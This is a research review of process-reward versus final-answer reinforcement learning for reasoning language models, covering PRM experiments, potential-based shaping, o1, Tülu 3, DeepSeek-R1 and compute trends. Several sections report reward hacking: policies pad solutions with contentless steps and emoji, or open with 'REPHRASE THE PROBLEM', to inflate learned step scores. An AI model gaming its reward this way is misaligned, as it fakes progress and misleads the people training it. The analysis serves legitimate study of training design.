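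Little can be concluded from the reversal between the two benchmarks. The model was very weak. In side experiments that trained on only one of the two datasets, it solved between 0.5 and 2.6 per cent of problems. If the main runs reached, say, 5 per cent on a test of about 500 MATH questions, a relative gain of 18 per cent would be four or five questions. The design also used a single reward at the end of each solution, so it lost the improvement in credit assignment that process rewards were supposed to provide. Pan and colleagues also trained the ORM on PRM800K to predict whether a solution contained a false step, rather than on final answers, so both reward models relied on human judgements of reasoning. The experiment does show that the way step scores are combined matters a lot, since taking the average or the minimum lowered accuracy on both benchmarks.

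None of these three teams compared step scores with reinforcement learning on the answer key alone, which later became the most important comparison. The closest they came was training a policy to imitate its own correct answers, which uses the key but never pushes the policy away from wrong attempts. Every training problem had a known answer, so the teams could have used a rule-based verifier.

### Padding

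Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, compared a training run that used only the answer check with runs that added a learned reward to it. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with PPO. They built the PRM with the Math-Shepherd recipe, using eight continuations per step and hard labels. The answer check had a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1.

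| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 |
| Answer check | 30.58 |
| Answer check + ORM | 30.57 |
| Answer check + PRM | 11.16 |
| Answer check + normalised PRM, after 2 passes through the data | 29.66 |
| Answer check + normalised PRM, after 5 passes | 12.36 |
| Answer check + PRM with clipping | 30.30 |
| Answer check + PRM with differences | 30.68 |
| Answer check + PRM with both | 31.44 |

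Adding the ORM made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict whether an answer is right adds nothing when a program can check the answer. With the PRM added, the policy was less than half as accurate as its starting model after one pass through the data, and it got worse after that.

The policy had learned to write many short steps. In one problem, the task was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The policy's solution opened with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which contain no mathematics but scored above 0.95. Later steps were single words and emoji. The total reward was 146.42. Each step can score at most 1 and a correct answer adds at most 5, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

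The PRM gave the emptiest of these steps low scores, 0.12 for "ready" and 0.13 for "nothing", so using it to rerank solutions by their lowest step score would have rejected the solution. But the training reward was the sum of the step scores, so even a low positive score increased it.

Suppose a correct solution has five necessary steps, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90. Another attempt contains only twenty easy remarks, which score 0.98 each, and never reaches an answer. The table compares four ways of turning these scores into a reward, with 5 added for a correct answer, as in the experiment.

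| Step reward | Five needed steps | Twenty easy steps | Five needed steps + 5 for the answer | Twenty easy steps, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 4.50 | 19.60 | 9.50 | 19.60 |
| Lowest score | 0.85 | 0.98 | 5.85 | 0.98 |
| Sum of shortfalls below 0.9 | −0.05 | 0 | 4.95 | 0 |
| Sum of changes from one step to the next | −0.05 | 0 | 4.95 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, the empty attempt earns twice as much as the correct solution. Ten easy steps are enough to outscore the correct solution, and even at 0.2 per step it would take only 48. A policy could in principle collect both rewards by solving the problem and then padding, and fifteen easy steps would bring its total to 24.2. In practice, rewards differ between attempts mostly because of length, so the updates mostly teach the policy to write longer attempts.

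The other three rules still give the easy steps a slightly higher step reward, because easy steps score well. But a twenty-first easy step adds nothing. The advantage of padding stays at 0.13 or less no matter how long the attempt is, and the reward for the answer outweighs it. For this reason, a later method called PURE trains on the lowest score.

Better labels would not have prevented the failure. A PRM that measures correctness gives full marks to a trivial but true remark, as OpenAI's did by counting neutral steps as positive. If the PRM measures usefulness instead, the same remark gets a score equal to the chance of success before it. On a problem the completer usually solves, restating the question therefore scores nearly as high as solving it, and the policy can restate the question repeatedly.

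### Clipping, differences and what they gained

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip sets a threshold, gives every step that scores above it a reward of zero, and penalizes each step below it by the shortfall, so no step can add to the total reward. Delta replaces each step's score with that score minus the next step's. When the algorithm adds up the rewards from a given step to the end, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving that step's own score plus the reward for the answer. The scores of later steps therefore cannot inflate the total.

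They also tested simpler fixes on artificial solutions, made by adding nonsense steps to a correct solution or repeating one of its sentences. With a fixed penalty per step, padded solutions often still scored higher than the originals, because an easy step could add more to the score than the penalty removed. Dividing by the number of steps failed when the repeated sentence was the final answer, because many copies of a high-scoring sentence raise the average. In full training they tried the normalisation from *DeepSeekMath*, which subtracts the average step score. This penalises below-average steps but still rewards padding with above-average ones. Training seemed to go well for two passes through the data and then collapsed.

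With Clip and Delta together, adding step scores to the answer check finally worked slightly better than the answer check alone. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When each policy always took its most probable next token, adding the step scores raised MATH accuracy in five cases, by between 0.2 and 0.9 points, and lowered it by 0.4 in the sixth. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. When the policies sampled their solutions at random, all six improved, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points, which is better evidence of a real effect. These gains are still small given that the method requires training a second model and generating eight continuations for every step in that model's training data.

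### Shaping a reward without changing the best policy

Reinforcement learning researchers had seen a version of the padding problem in the 1990s. In one experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward on each lap, because it lost no reward when it moved away from the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Let s be the current state, which for a language model is the problem plus the text so far, and let s′ be the state after the next step. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called the potential, to each state. Then add this to the ordinary reward for the step:

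added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the added reward is the change in potential, so an agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses the same amount if it moves back.

The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged takes a few lines, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short version. Add up the extra rewards over an attempt of T steps. Each intermediate potential appears twice, once with a plus sign as the state the agent enters and once with a minus sign as the state it leaves, so all of them cancel. If G is the original total reward, the new total is:

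G′ = G + γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The first state is the problem, which the policy doesn't choose. The final term disappears in endless tasks if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, and in finite tasks if the designer sets the potential of every finished attempt to zero. Every policy's expected total then shifts by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same.

The padding example shows the cancellation. If the PRM score is the potential and the bare problem scores 0.60, the five-step solution moves through 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90 and ends at zero. The changes are +0.35, −0.05, −0.05, +0.05 and −0.90, which add up to −0.60. The changes over the twenty easy steps are +0.38, then eighteen zeros, then −0.98, which also add up to −0.60, so only the answer check now separates the two attempts.

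*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a loop can still contain steps with a positive reward, contrary to a common belief, but looping brings no gain overall because the discounted sum of the added rewards over an attempt is the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. Summed PRM scores are a reward of this other kind. Delta is close to potential-based shaping but is not an instance of it, because its rewards cancel down to a score that the policy can still influence through its choice of step.

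Potential-based shaping can make learning faster because the policy gets feedback before the end, but the theorem also limits its use for safety. If two policies reach the right answer equally often, they get the same shaped reward on average, even if one reasons honestly and the other guesses. Because the shaping terms cancel, neither padding nor sound reasoning earns anything beyond its effect on the final answer. A developer who wants training to prefer sound reasoning for its own sake has to use a reward without the theorem's guarantee, and then find another way to stop the policy from exploiting it.

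### Rewarding progress under another policy

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, appeared in the same month as Gao and colleagues' paper and reported much larger gains from step rewards. The team argued that a step reward should measure the change in the chance of success, not the chance itself. When they used the chance of success as the step reward, the policy learned to begin its answer to every question with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which kept the chance of success high without improving it. Asked for the value of x² + y² − z² + 2xy at x = −3, y = 5 and z = −4, the policy wrote that it would plug in the values and gave −2 instead of the correct answer, −12. Several training runs got stuck in the same way.

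The chance of success depends on who finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call the model that does so the prover, and write the progress made by a step as:

A^μ = (prover's success rate after the step) − (prover's success rate before it)

where μ stands for the prover. Rephrasing the problem scores about zero under any prover, since it makes success no likelier.

If the policy is its own prover, the update points in the same direction as training on final answers alone. Very strong and very weak provers don't help either, because a very strong one solves the problem after both good and bad steps, and a very weak one fails after both. Useful provers have intermediate strength and differ somewhat from the policy, but not so much that they reward steps the policy can't build on.

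For example, the prover can be the policy itself given K attempts, succeeding if any of them is right. If the policy succeeds from a given point with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose q is 0.5 after a good step and 0.2 after a bad one. With one attempt, the gap between the steps is 0.30. With four attempts, the prover's success rates are 0.94 and 0.59, and the gap widens slightly to 0.35. With 32 attempts, both rates are above 0.999 and the gap nearly disappears. On harder problems, where the policy rarely succeeds from any point, the gap keeps widening up to a larger K. In experiments on guided search, four attempts worked best.

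Running the prover at every step of training would take a lot of compute, so Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict its success rate. They then trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma on MATH, adding the predicted progress to the outcome reward. The resulting policies were more than 6 percentage points more accurate than policies trained on outcome rewards alone, and they reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training steps. They also solved problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The best prover for both sizes was the 2-billion-parameter model, even though it was weaker than the 9-billion-parameter model it helped train.

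Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration. Outcome rewards lower the probability of every step in a failed attempt, including the good ones. Progress rewards give credit to a good opening even if a later step is wrong, so the policy keeps sampling such openings until it learns to complete them correctly.

The paper draws on potential-based shaping but does not strictly follow it. Its training rule credits each step with its own progress and ignores later changes. If each step were instead credited with all the progress from that point on, the intermediate changes would cancel and leave only the final result. The paper's rule pushes the policy towards steps that help the prover, but it loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

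The size of the gain is harder to judge, partly because the paper describes the outcome-only baseline in two ways. The formula uses an exact answer check, but the text says the reward comes from an ORM, so it is somewhat unclear how progress rewards would compare with a plain answer key. The solutions were at most 512 tokens long, far shorter than those of later reasoning models. The policies became stronger than their provers within a few updates. The fixed provers still helped, but the team had no automatic way to choose a good prover as the policy changed.

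Uesato and Lightman had asked people whether each step was correct. Setlur and colleagues openly disagreed with this approach, arguing that step rewards should serve only to produce more right answers, since a model may need "simpler, repetitive, and even incorrect steps" to find one. Under their reward, the false claim that every rectangle with a perimeter of 20 is a square earns a bonus if the prover reaches the correct answer, 25, more often with it than without it.

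## Late 2024 to 2025: training on final answers at scale

The step-reward experiments of 2023 and 2024 trained models of at most 9 billion parameters, mostly on solutions a few hundred tokens long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasoned for much longer before answering and did far better on hard mathematics and programming than the company's earlier models. OpenAI did not say what it had rewarded in training, and many outsiders guessed that it had used its work on process supervision. In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published recipes for models in the same class. Both companies based rewards on final answers and did not use a process reward model (PRM).

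### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports many results but gives little detail about the method. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems. o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt per problem, 83 per cent with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. OpenAI attributed the improvement to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent thinking. During training, o1 learned to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when one was not working.

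The scoring function shows that OpenAI was still using a learned reward model for reranking, the use for which the 2023 evidence for PRMs had been strongest. It is unknown whether this model scored steps or whole solutions.

OpenAI also explained why it hid o1's chain of thought from users. It hoped to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating someone, and it thought this would work only if the model could write freely. It therefore ruled out training the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users, though this did not exclude rewarding steps for being correct or useful. In May 2023 OpenAI had presented human approval of each step as a safety benefit, but sixteen months later it gave a safety reason not to train the steps to win some kinds of approval.

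### The guess that o1 used process rewards

There was decent circumstantial evidence that OpenAI used process rewards to train o1. Hunter Lightman, lead author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, was on the o1 team and discussed the model in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*. When o1 came out, the textbook author Nathan Lambert proposed in *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that OpenAI rewarded each reasoning step as well as the right answer. Training could then restart a failed solution from its first bad step, which would give the algorithm several attempts with the same opening and different rewards. He also suspected that when answering users, o1 wrote several candidates for each step and rated them itself.

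Others reported similar guesses in less detail. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, and linked this to the 2023 paper. The news report *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* said the training rewarded "desired reasoning steps", though it also noted that OpenAI had disclosed no details of the training. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework inspired by o1, made process supervision one of its main components.

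The Alignment Forum post *o1 a technical primer* laid out four hypotheses, following a talk by the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter:

- **Guess and check:** sample many attempts, keep those that pass a check, and train on them.
- **Process rewards:** score partial attempts and train against the scores.
- **Search:** explore branching continuations, as game-playing programs do, and train the model on what the search finds.
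- **Learning to correct:** splice wrong and right attempts into a single text in which the writer makes a mistake and fixes it, and train on that.

Rush thought that something involving process rewards was the likeliest.

Lambert had changed his mind by early December. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued that a large set of problems with checkable answers, plus a great deal of reinforcement learning, could produce a model like o1 without step rewards. OpenAI's chart of accuracy against thinking time had been one piece of evidence for search, because it seemed to imply that someone could control how long the model thought. Lambert pointed out that anyone could draw such a chart by sampling many answers from one ordinary model and sorting them by length. He also quoted a remark from OpenAI that training a model on its own chains of thought worked "even better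 than having humans write chains of thought for it", which counts against the version CSET had heard.

His new guess still included some supervision of steps. He expected OpenAI to have other models read failed attempts, find where they went wrong and suggest a continuation, an approach he called close in spirit to process rewards. He could imagine OpenAI using real process rewards to create early training examples, but did not expect the company to scale up those rewards.

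### Tülu 3 and the name RLVR

Lambert changed his mind partly because of work at his own laboratory, the Allen Institute for AI. In November, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepMind had already trained policies on final answers in 2022, and Gao and colleagues had used an answer check as a baseline a month before *Tülu 3*. But *Tülu 3* came with its data and code, so anyone with enough hardware could repeat the training.

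RLVR was the last of three stages. The first trained the model to imitate good answers, and the second was preference tuning, which used pairs of better and worse answers. The released RLVR problems cover school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. The table gives scores for the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and HumanEval tests programming.

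| Benchmark | After imitation | After preference tuning | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Average without safety tests | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |

The only large gain was 7.4 points on MATH, and nearly half of it recovered what the model had lost in preference tuning. Performance on programming, which the RLVR problems didn't cover, fell slightly. On these numbers, RLVR was a useful but minor final step. The more suggestive result came when the team kept running RLVR well past the point where it helped with general use. According to Interconnects, the model began to write things like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought, much as o1 did.

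### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two models, and R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek suspected that imitation would limit the model, because people often leave their checking and second thoughts out of the solutions they write.

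The prompt included instructions to put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to whether the answer passed a rule-based check (the accuracy reward) and whether the model used the markers (the format reward). Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning.

Early readers complained that DeepSeek had published next to nothing about its training problems. A later version of the report lists them.

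| Subject | Problems | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | The final number, expression or equation matches the reference |
| Programming | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | The code passes a set of tests |
| Science | 22,000 multiple-choice questions | The chosen option is correct |
| Logic | 15,000 | The chosen option or number is correct |

DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from its training set because their correctness is hard to determine. Lightman had named proofs in 2023 as a natural use for step-checking, so this left out the part of mathematics where process rewards were arguably most needed.

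Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent with one attempt per problem, and majority voting raised it to 86.7 per cent. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55 per cent to 90 per cent. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, and DeepSeek put the rental cost at $202,000. That excludes training the base model, which took far more computing time.

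DeepSeek had first tried the same method on smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. They presumably didn't produce useful long reasoning often enough for training to strengthen it. A 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics did improve in a later run, so size was not the only reason for the failure. Still, most of the experiments in which step rewards had helped used models this small, so the researchers who favoured each kind of reward were often starting from quite different models.

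### Longer reasoning and self-correction

R1-Zero's responses grew during training from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Attempts that checked their work or tried another approach presumably succeeded more often, so GRPO made them more likely. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one much-quoted solution to an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" partway through and started again from the beginning.

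Part of the increase in these counts may reflect length alone, since longer responses contain more of most words. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The late surge in "wait" came at about the same time, so the higher limit may have contributed to it.

The model was not rewarded for self-correction itself, but it may have learned the habit from the base model's training data. That data included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledged that this may have exposed the model indirectly to other systems' reasoning. As a check, DeepSeek applied the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released the month before o1. It reached 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4o, so text copied from o1 was not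 necessary. The check doesn't rule out learning from text by people who notice and fix their own mistakes. *On DeepSeek's r1*, a commentary written at the model's release, points out that the basic problem-solving strategies are all over the training data. On that reading, reinforcement learning taught the model when to use habits it had already picked up.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against 79.2 for o1. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards and added a small reward for staying in one language. For general requests, where no rule could judge the answer, it used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.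 It used these only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. The harmlessness model scored the chain of thought as well as the answer, a kind of training OpenAI had ruled out for o1.

### Rewarding code that passes tests

Two correct programs for the same problem can look very different, so a verifier for code has to run them. It compiles the submission, runs it on a series of inputs, compares each output with the expected one, and stops the program if it exceeds a time or memory limit. The simplest reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

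The usefulness of such a reward depends on how thorough the tests are. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with 0 as its "largest so far". It will be right whenever the list contains a positive number, but wrong on −3, −7, −5. If no test has a list of only negative numbers, training reinforces this faulty program as much as a correct one. Time limits matter too, because without them a program that tries every possibility gets the same reward as an efficient one.

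Contest websites often keep their full tests private, so *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek made new ones while assembling worked solutions to about 7,700 contest problems. A language model wrote programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek discarded any test that known-correct submissions failed, then selected tests that caught known-wrong submissions.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much reinforcement learning improved performance on such problems. It compares o1, a version of o1 trained further on programming (o1-ioi), and an early version of o3, o1's successor. Their ratings come from simulated contests on Codeforces, a programming competition website.

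| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi | 1,807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting solutions that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98 |
| o3, early version | 2,724 | 99.8 |

OpenAI built the selection procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 solutions and generators for 256 random test inputs. The system grouped solutions that gave identical outputs on all of these inputs, then used a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests to choose 50 solutions to submit. It scored 213 points, while picking 50 solutions at random would have scored 156 on average. The gold medal threshold was about 360.

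OpenAI's o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions. The team sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. On problems where an answer is hard to verify, o3 often checked its own work by writing a slow but simple program alongside its fast one and comparing their outputs on small cases. OpenAI's researchers had designed similar checks by hand for o1-ioi, and they report that in o3 the strategy emerged from reinforcement learning.

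Here end-to-end training replaced a hand-built structure, a striking example of what Ought had called the bitter lesson. It is weaker evidence about process rewards, because o3 had much more training compute than o1, and OpenAI did not say in its account of the results what the reinforcement learning rewarded. The comparison shows that training can remove the need for a hand-built selection system, including its learned scorer, when the model answers, but a PRM could still have been used in training.

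### Why Moonshot and DeepSeek did without step scores

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe Moonshot's recipe, which resembles DeepSeek's. The reward depends on whether an attempt is right or wrong. Code has to pass test cases, and a trained model grades free-form answers that a simple comparison would misjudge. They say only that the model reached its results without a PRM, but argue more fully against value functions, which predict the reward still to come.

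Suppose a policy has an 80 per cent chance of solving a problem, then writes a false step that cuts the chance to 30 per cent. It notices the error, repairs it, and gets the right answer. An accurate value function would give the false step an advantage of −0.5, so training would discourage it. Du and colleagues object that such steps are valuable, because a model learns to recover from mistakes by practising recovery. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the whole attempt gets a positive advantage, including the false step, and the model learns the pattern of trial and error.

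The argument applies equally to a PRM that gives false steps lower scores, but it isn't conclusive. In the same example, the value function would give the repair an advantage of +0.5, so training with it would also teach recovery, and more precisely. The policy might get less practice at recovery, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to repair. It would take an experiment to tell whether that loss outweighs the better credit assignment.

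*DeepSeek-R1* gives a more practical objection to value functions. When a model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, it is hard to predict from the first part of an attempt how it will end. DeepSeek also ran a small experiment with PPO's λ setting, which controls how much a token's advantage depends on the value function's later predictions and how much on the attempt's final reward. Without discounting, the final reward's weight is λ raised to the number of tokens still to come. At the usual setting of 0.95, this weight is about 0.6 per cent for a token 100 tokens from the end, and practically zero at 1,000. At λ = 1 the weight is 1 for every token, and the value function serves only as a baseline. On MATH, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at 0.95 and nearly as well at 1. PPO therefore worked better when it relied less on learned predictions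 about unfinished attempts. But a value function learns alongside the policy from final rewards alone, so this is at best indirect evidence about PRMs trained on step labels.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for abandoning PRMs themselves:

1. It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning. OpenAI's 2023 team had dealt with this by training its generator to write one step per line, but a chain of thought that wanders, doubles back and starts again has no such natural divisions.
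2. It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes more computation and complicates everything else.

Longer reasoning makes the second problem much worse. An attempt of 10,000 tokens might be divided into 100 steps. Labelling it by the Math-Shepherd method, with eight continuations per step averaging 5,000 tokens each, would take 4 million tokens, or 400 times the length of the attempt.

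The third reason, unlike the first two, has nothing to do with steps. It led DeepSeek to avoid both learned outcome reward models (ORMs) and learned PRMs on reasoning problems. DeepSeek also reported that a language model can judge answers robustly if it has a reference answer to compare them with. In DeepSeek's experience, then, the important distinction seems to be whether a judge is given the correct answer. PRMs and ORMs normally have to judge without it.

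DeepSeek also criticized PRMs less harshly than later retellings suggest. It listed them under unsuccessful attempts, along with a tree search of the kind Rush had considered, but introduced the list by warning that these failures did not mean the approaches could not produce good reasoning models. It found PRMs good at reranking and guiding a search, but judged their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. *On DeepSeek's r1* notes that Lifan Yuan, lead author of *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, promptly argued that the problems could be solved.

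### No controlled comparison

A fair test would train two copies of one base model on the same problems with the same amount of computation, rewarding steps in one and final answers in the other. The published accounts of o1, o3, Tülu 3, Kimi k1.5 and R1 contain no such test. DeepSeek refers to its own experiments with PRMs but gives no accuracy figures for them and does not describe how it trained the PRM or turned its scores into a reward. The last omission matters because Gao and colleagues' PRM either severely reduced a small model's accuracy or improved it slightly, depending on how they used its scores. Readers therefore can't tell whether DeepSeek found a limit of process rewards or a fault in one design.

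Cost alone probably doesn't explain the lack of a careful comparison. At DeepSeek's prices, a second R1-Zero run would have added about $200,000, plus the cost of the process reward model and its labels. But a company with a working recipe has little reason to pay to show that process rewards work less well.

Even if DeepSeek's recipe had clearly beaten a PRM, that would not have shown whether the PRM did worse because it scored steps or because its scores were learned. Separating the two would take further comparisons, such as a learned outcome score against a learned step score, or a plain answer check against the same check with step scores added. The small-model studies of 2023 and 2024 made such comparisons and mostly found gains from step scores. None of the reports in this group tested whether those gains hold in a model of R1's size with reasoning twenty or more times as long.

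R1-Zero showed that, given a strong base model and many problems with answer keys, a developer can reach the level of o1 on competition mathematics without scoring individual steps. Many informed people had doubted this a few months earlier. The result removed the main commercial reason to pay for step labels on such problems. Two companies independently settled on the cheaper method, which is also some evidence that PRMs did not offer large, easy gains. But R1-Zero leaves open whether step scores would have improved the result.

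After reading DeepSeek's report, Rush wrote that of the four possibilities he had considered for o1, the answer was "just Guess and Check". Strictly, this describes how DeepSeek trained R1. Similar scores from an outside replication make it more plausible that OpenAI did something similar, but they don't prove it.

### Reinforcement learning in late 2026

In January 2025, reinforcement learning was still a small part of training a large model. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compares the computing time used for pretraining (the initial phase of learning to predict text) and for reinforcement learning in three models.

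| Model | Pretraining (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 0.05 |
| Beam (Reflection), October 2026 | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines), November 2026 | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 4 |

The pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small is Lambert's estimate. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because much of the time goes to sampling attempts, which uses the hardware less fully. Even so, the change since R1 is very large. Beam's training used more than 100 million rollouts, about twenty times as many as R1-Zero's.

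Lambert relies on figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for the largest developers. In these figures, post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from 5 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67 per cent to 7 per cent. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and none of the figures separates reinforcement learning from the rest of post-training.

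In Lambert's account, RLVR is now one of the three standard methods of post-training, along with supervised fine-tuning and learning from preferences. Large runs train agents across about a million environments and use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks. He describes reinforcement learning at this scale as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput, and says the learning signal comes mainly from how the training data is constructed. The figures don't divide compute by type of reward, so they don't show how much goes to checking final answers and how much to judging work that has no answer key.

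## Explanations for the success of final-answer rewards

DeepSeek and Moonshot published no controlled comparison, so researchers have had to infer from other evidence why final-answer rewards did so well. There are four main explanations. A fixed rule may be harder to exploit than a learned score. Judgements of single steps may contain too many errors. Penalties for wrong steps may discourage useful exploration. Finally, the base model may already have had the skills, so a crude reward was enough to bring them out. All four could be partly true, but they have different implications for when step rewards should help.

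### Rules and learned scores

The table sorts the main experiments by what the reward covers and where it comes from.

| | Checked by a rule | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole attempt** | Answer keys and code tests: Tülu 3, Kimi k1.5, DeepSeek-R1 | ORMs: Uesato, Lightman, Wang, Gao and their colleagues |
| **Each step** | Proof assistants that check each line; an experiment of July 2026 | PRMs: Uesato, Lightman, Wang, Gao, Setlur and their colleagues |

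The well-known comparison of 2025 was between DeepSeek's answer checks and process reward models (PRMs), which differ in both what they grade and how. DeepSeek's checks used fixed rules to grade the final answer, while PRMs are trained models that grade each reasoning step.

Comparisons between neighbouring boxes are more informative because they change one thing at a time. In DeepMind's and Math-Shepherd's training runs, PRMs did about as well as outcome reward models (ORMs) or slightly better, and in Gao and colleagues' runs, adding an ORM to an answer check made no difference. These results give no evidence that scoring steps is harmful in itself. The cleanest test would compare the two rule-checked boxes, which is why the July 2026 experiment in the next section is of interest.

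A learned score gives the policy more flaws to exploit, which was one of DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding PRMs. If those flaws are the main explanation, learned outcome scores should also fail under long training. DeepSeek evidently expected this, since it used its helpfulness model only near the end of R1's training. But Gao and colleagues fixed their padding failure by changing how they added up the step scores while keeping the same PRM, so in that case at least, the problem was not simply that the score was learned.

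The table also doesn't show where the information in a learned score comes from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) point out in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a developer can train a PRM without any step-level feedback. Math-Shepherd's PRM, for example, scored steps, but all the information about correctness used to train it came from an answer key.

### Errors in judging steps

A judge that is accurate about single steps can still reject most long correct solutions. If it is right about each step 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes all 50 steps of a correct solution is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. By step 14, it will have wrongly rejected a step in about half of correct solutions, and under the first-mistake convention every later step also counts as wrong. To pass half of the correct 50-step solutions, the judge would have to be right about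 98.6 per cent of steps. An answer check that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only one judgement per solution, so it passes 95 per cent of the correct ones.

Real step labels have been less accurate than this. In a small check, Math-Shepherd's labels agreed with human labels on 86 per cent of steps. At that rate, about one in 1,900 correct 50-step solutions would pass on every step.

A clean pass, when it happens, is still good evidence that a solution is correct. With the 95 per cent judge, a solution containing one false step passes only 0.4 per cent of the time, and a correct solution is 19 times as likely to pass. Counting the steps the judge flags does not separate correct from incorrect solutions well, because the judge flags 2.5 steps on average in a correct solution and 3.4 in a solution with one false step, while chance typically moves the count by about 1.5.

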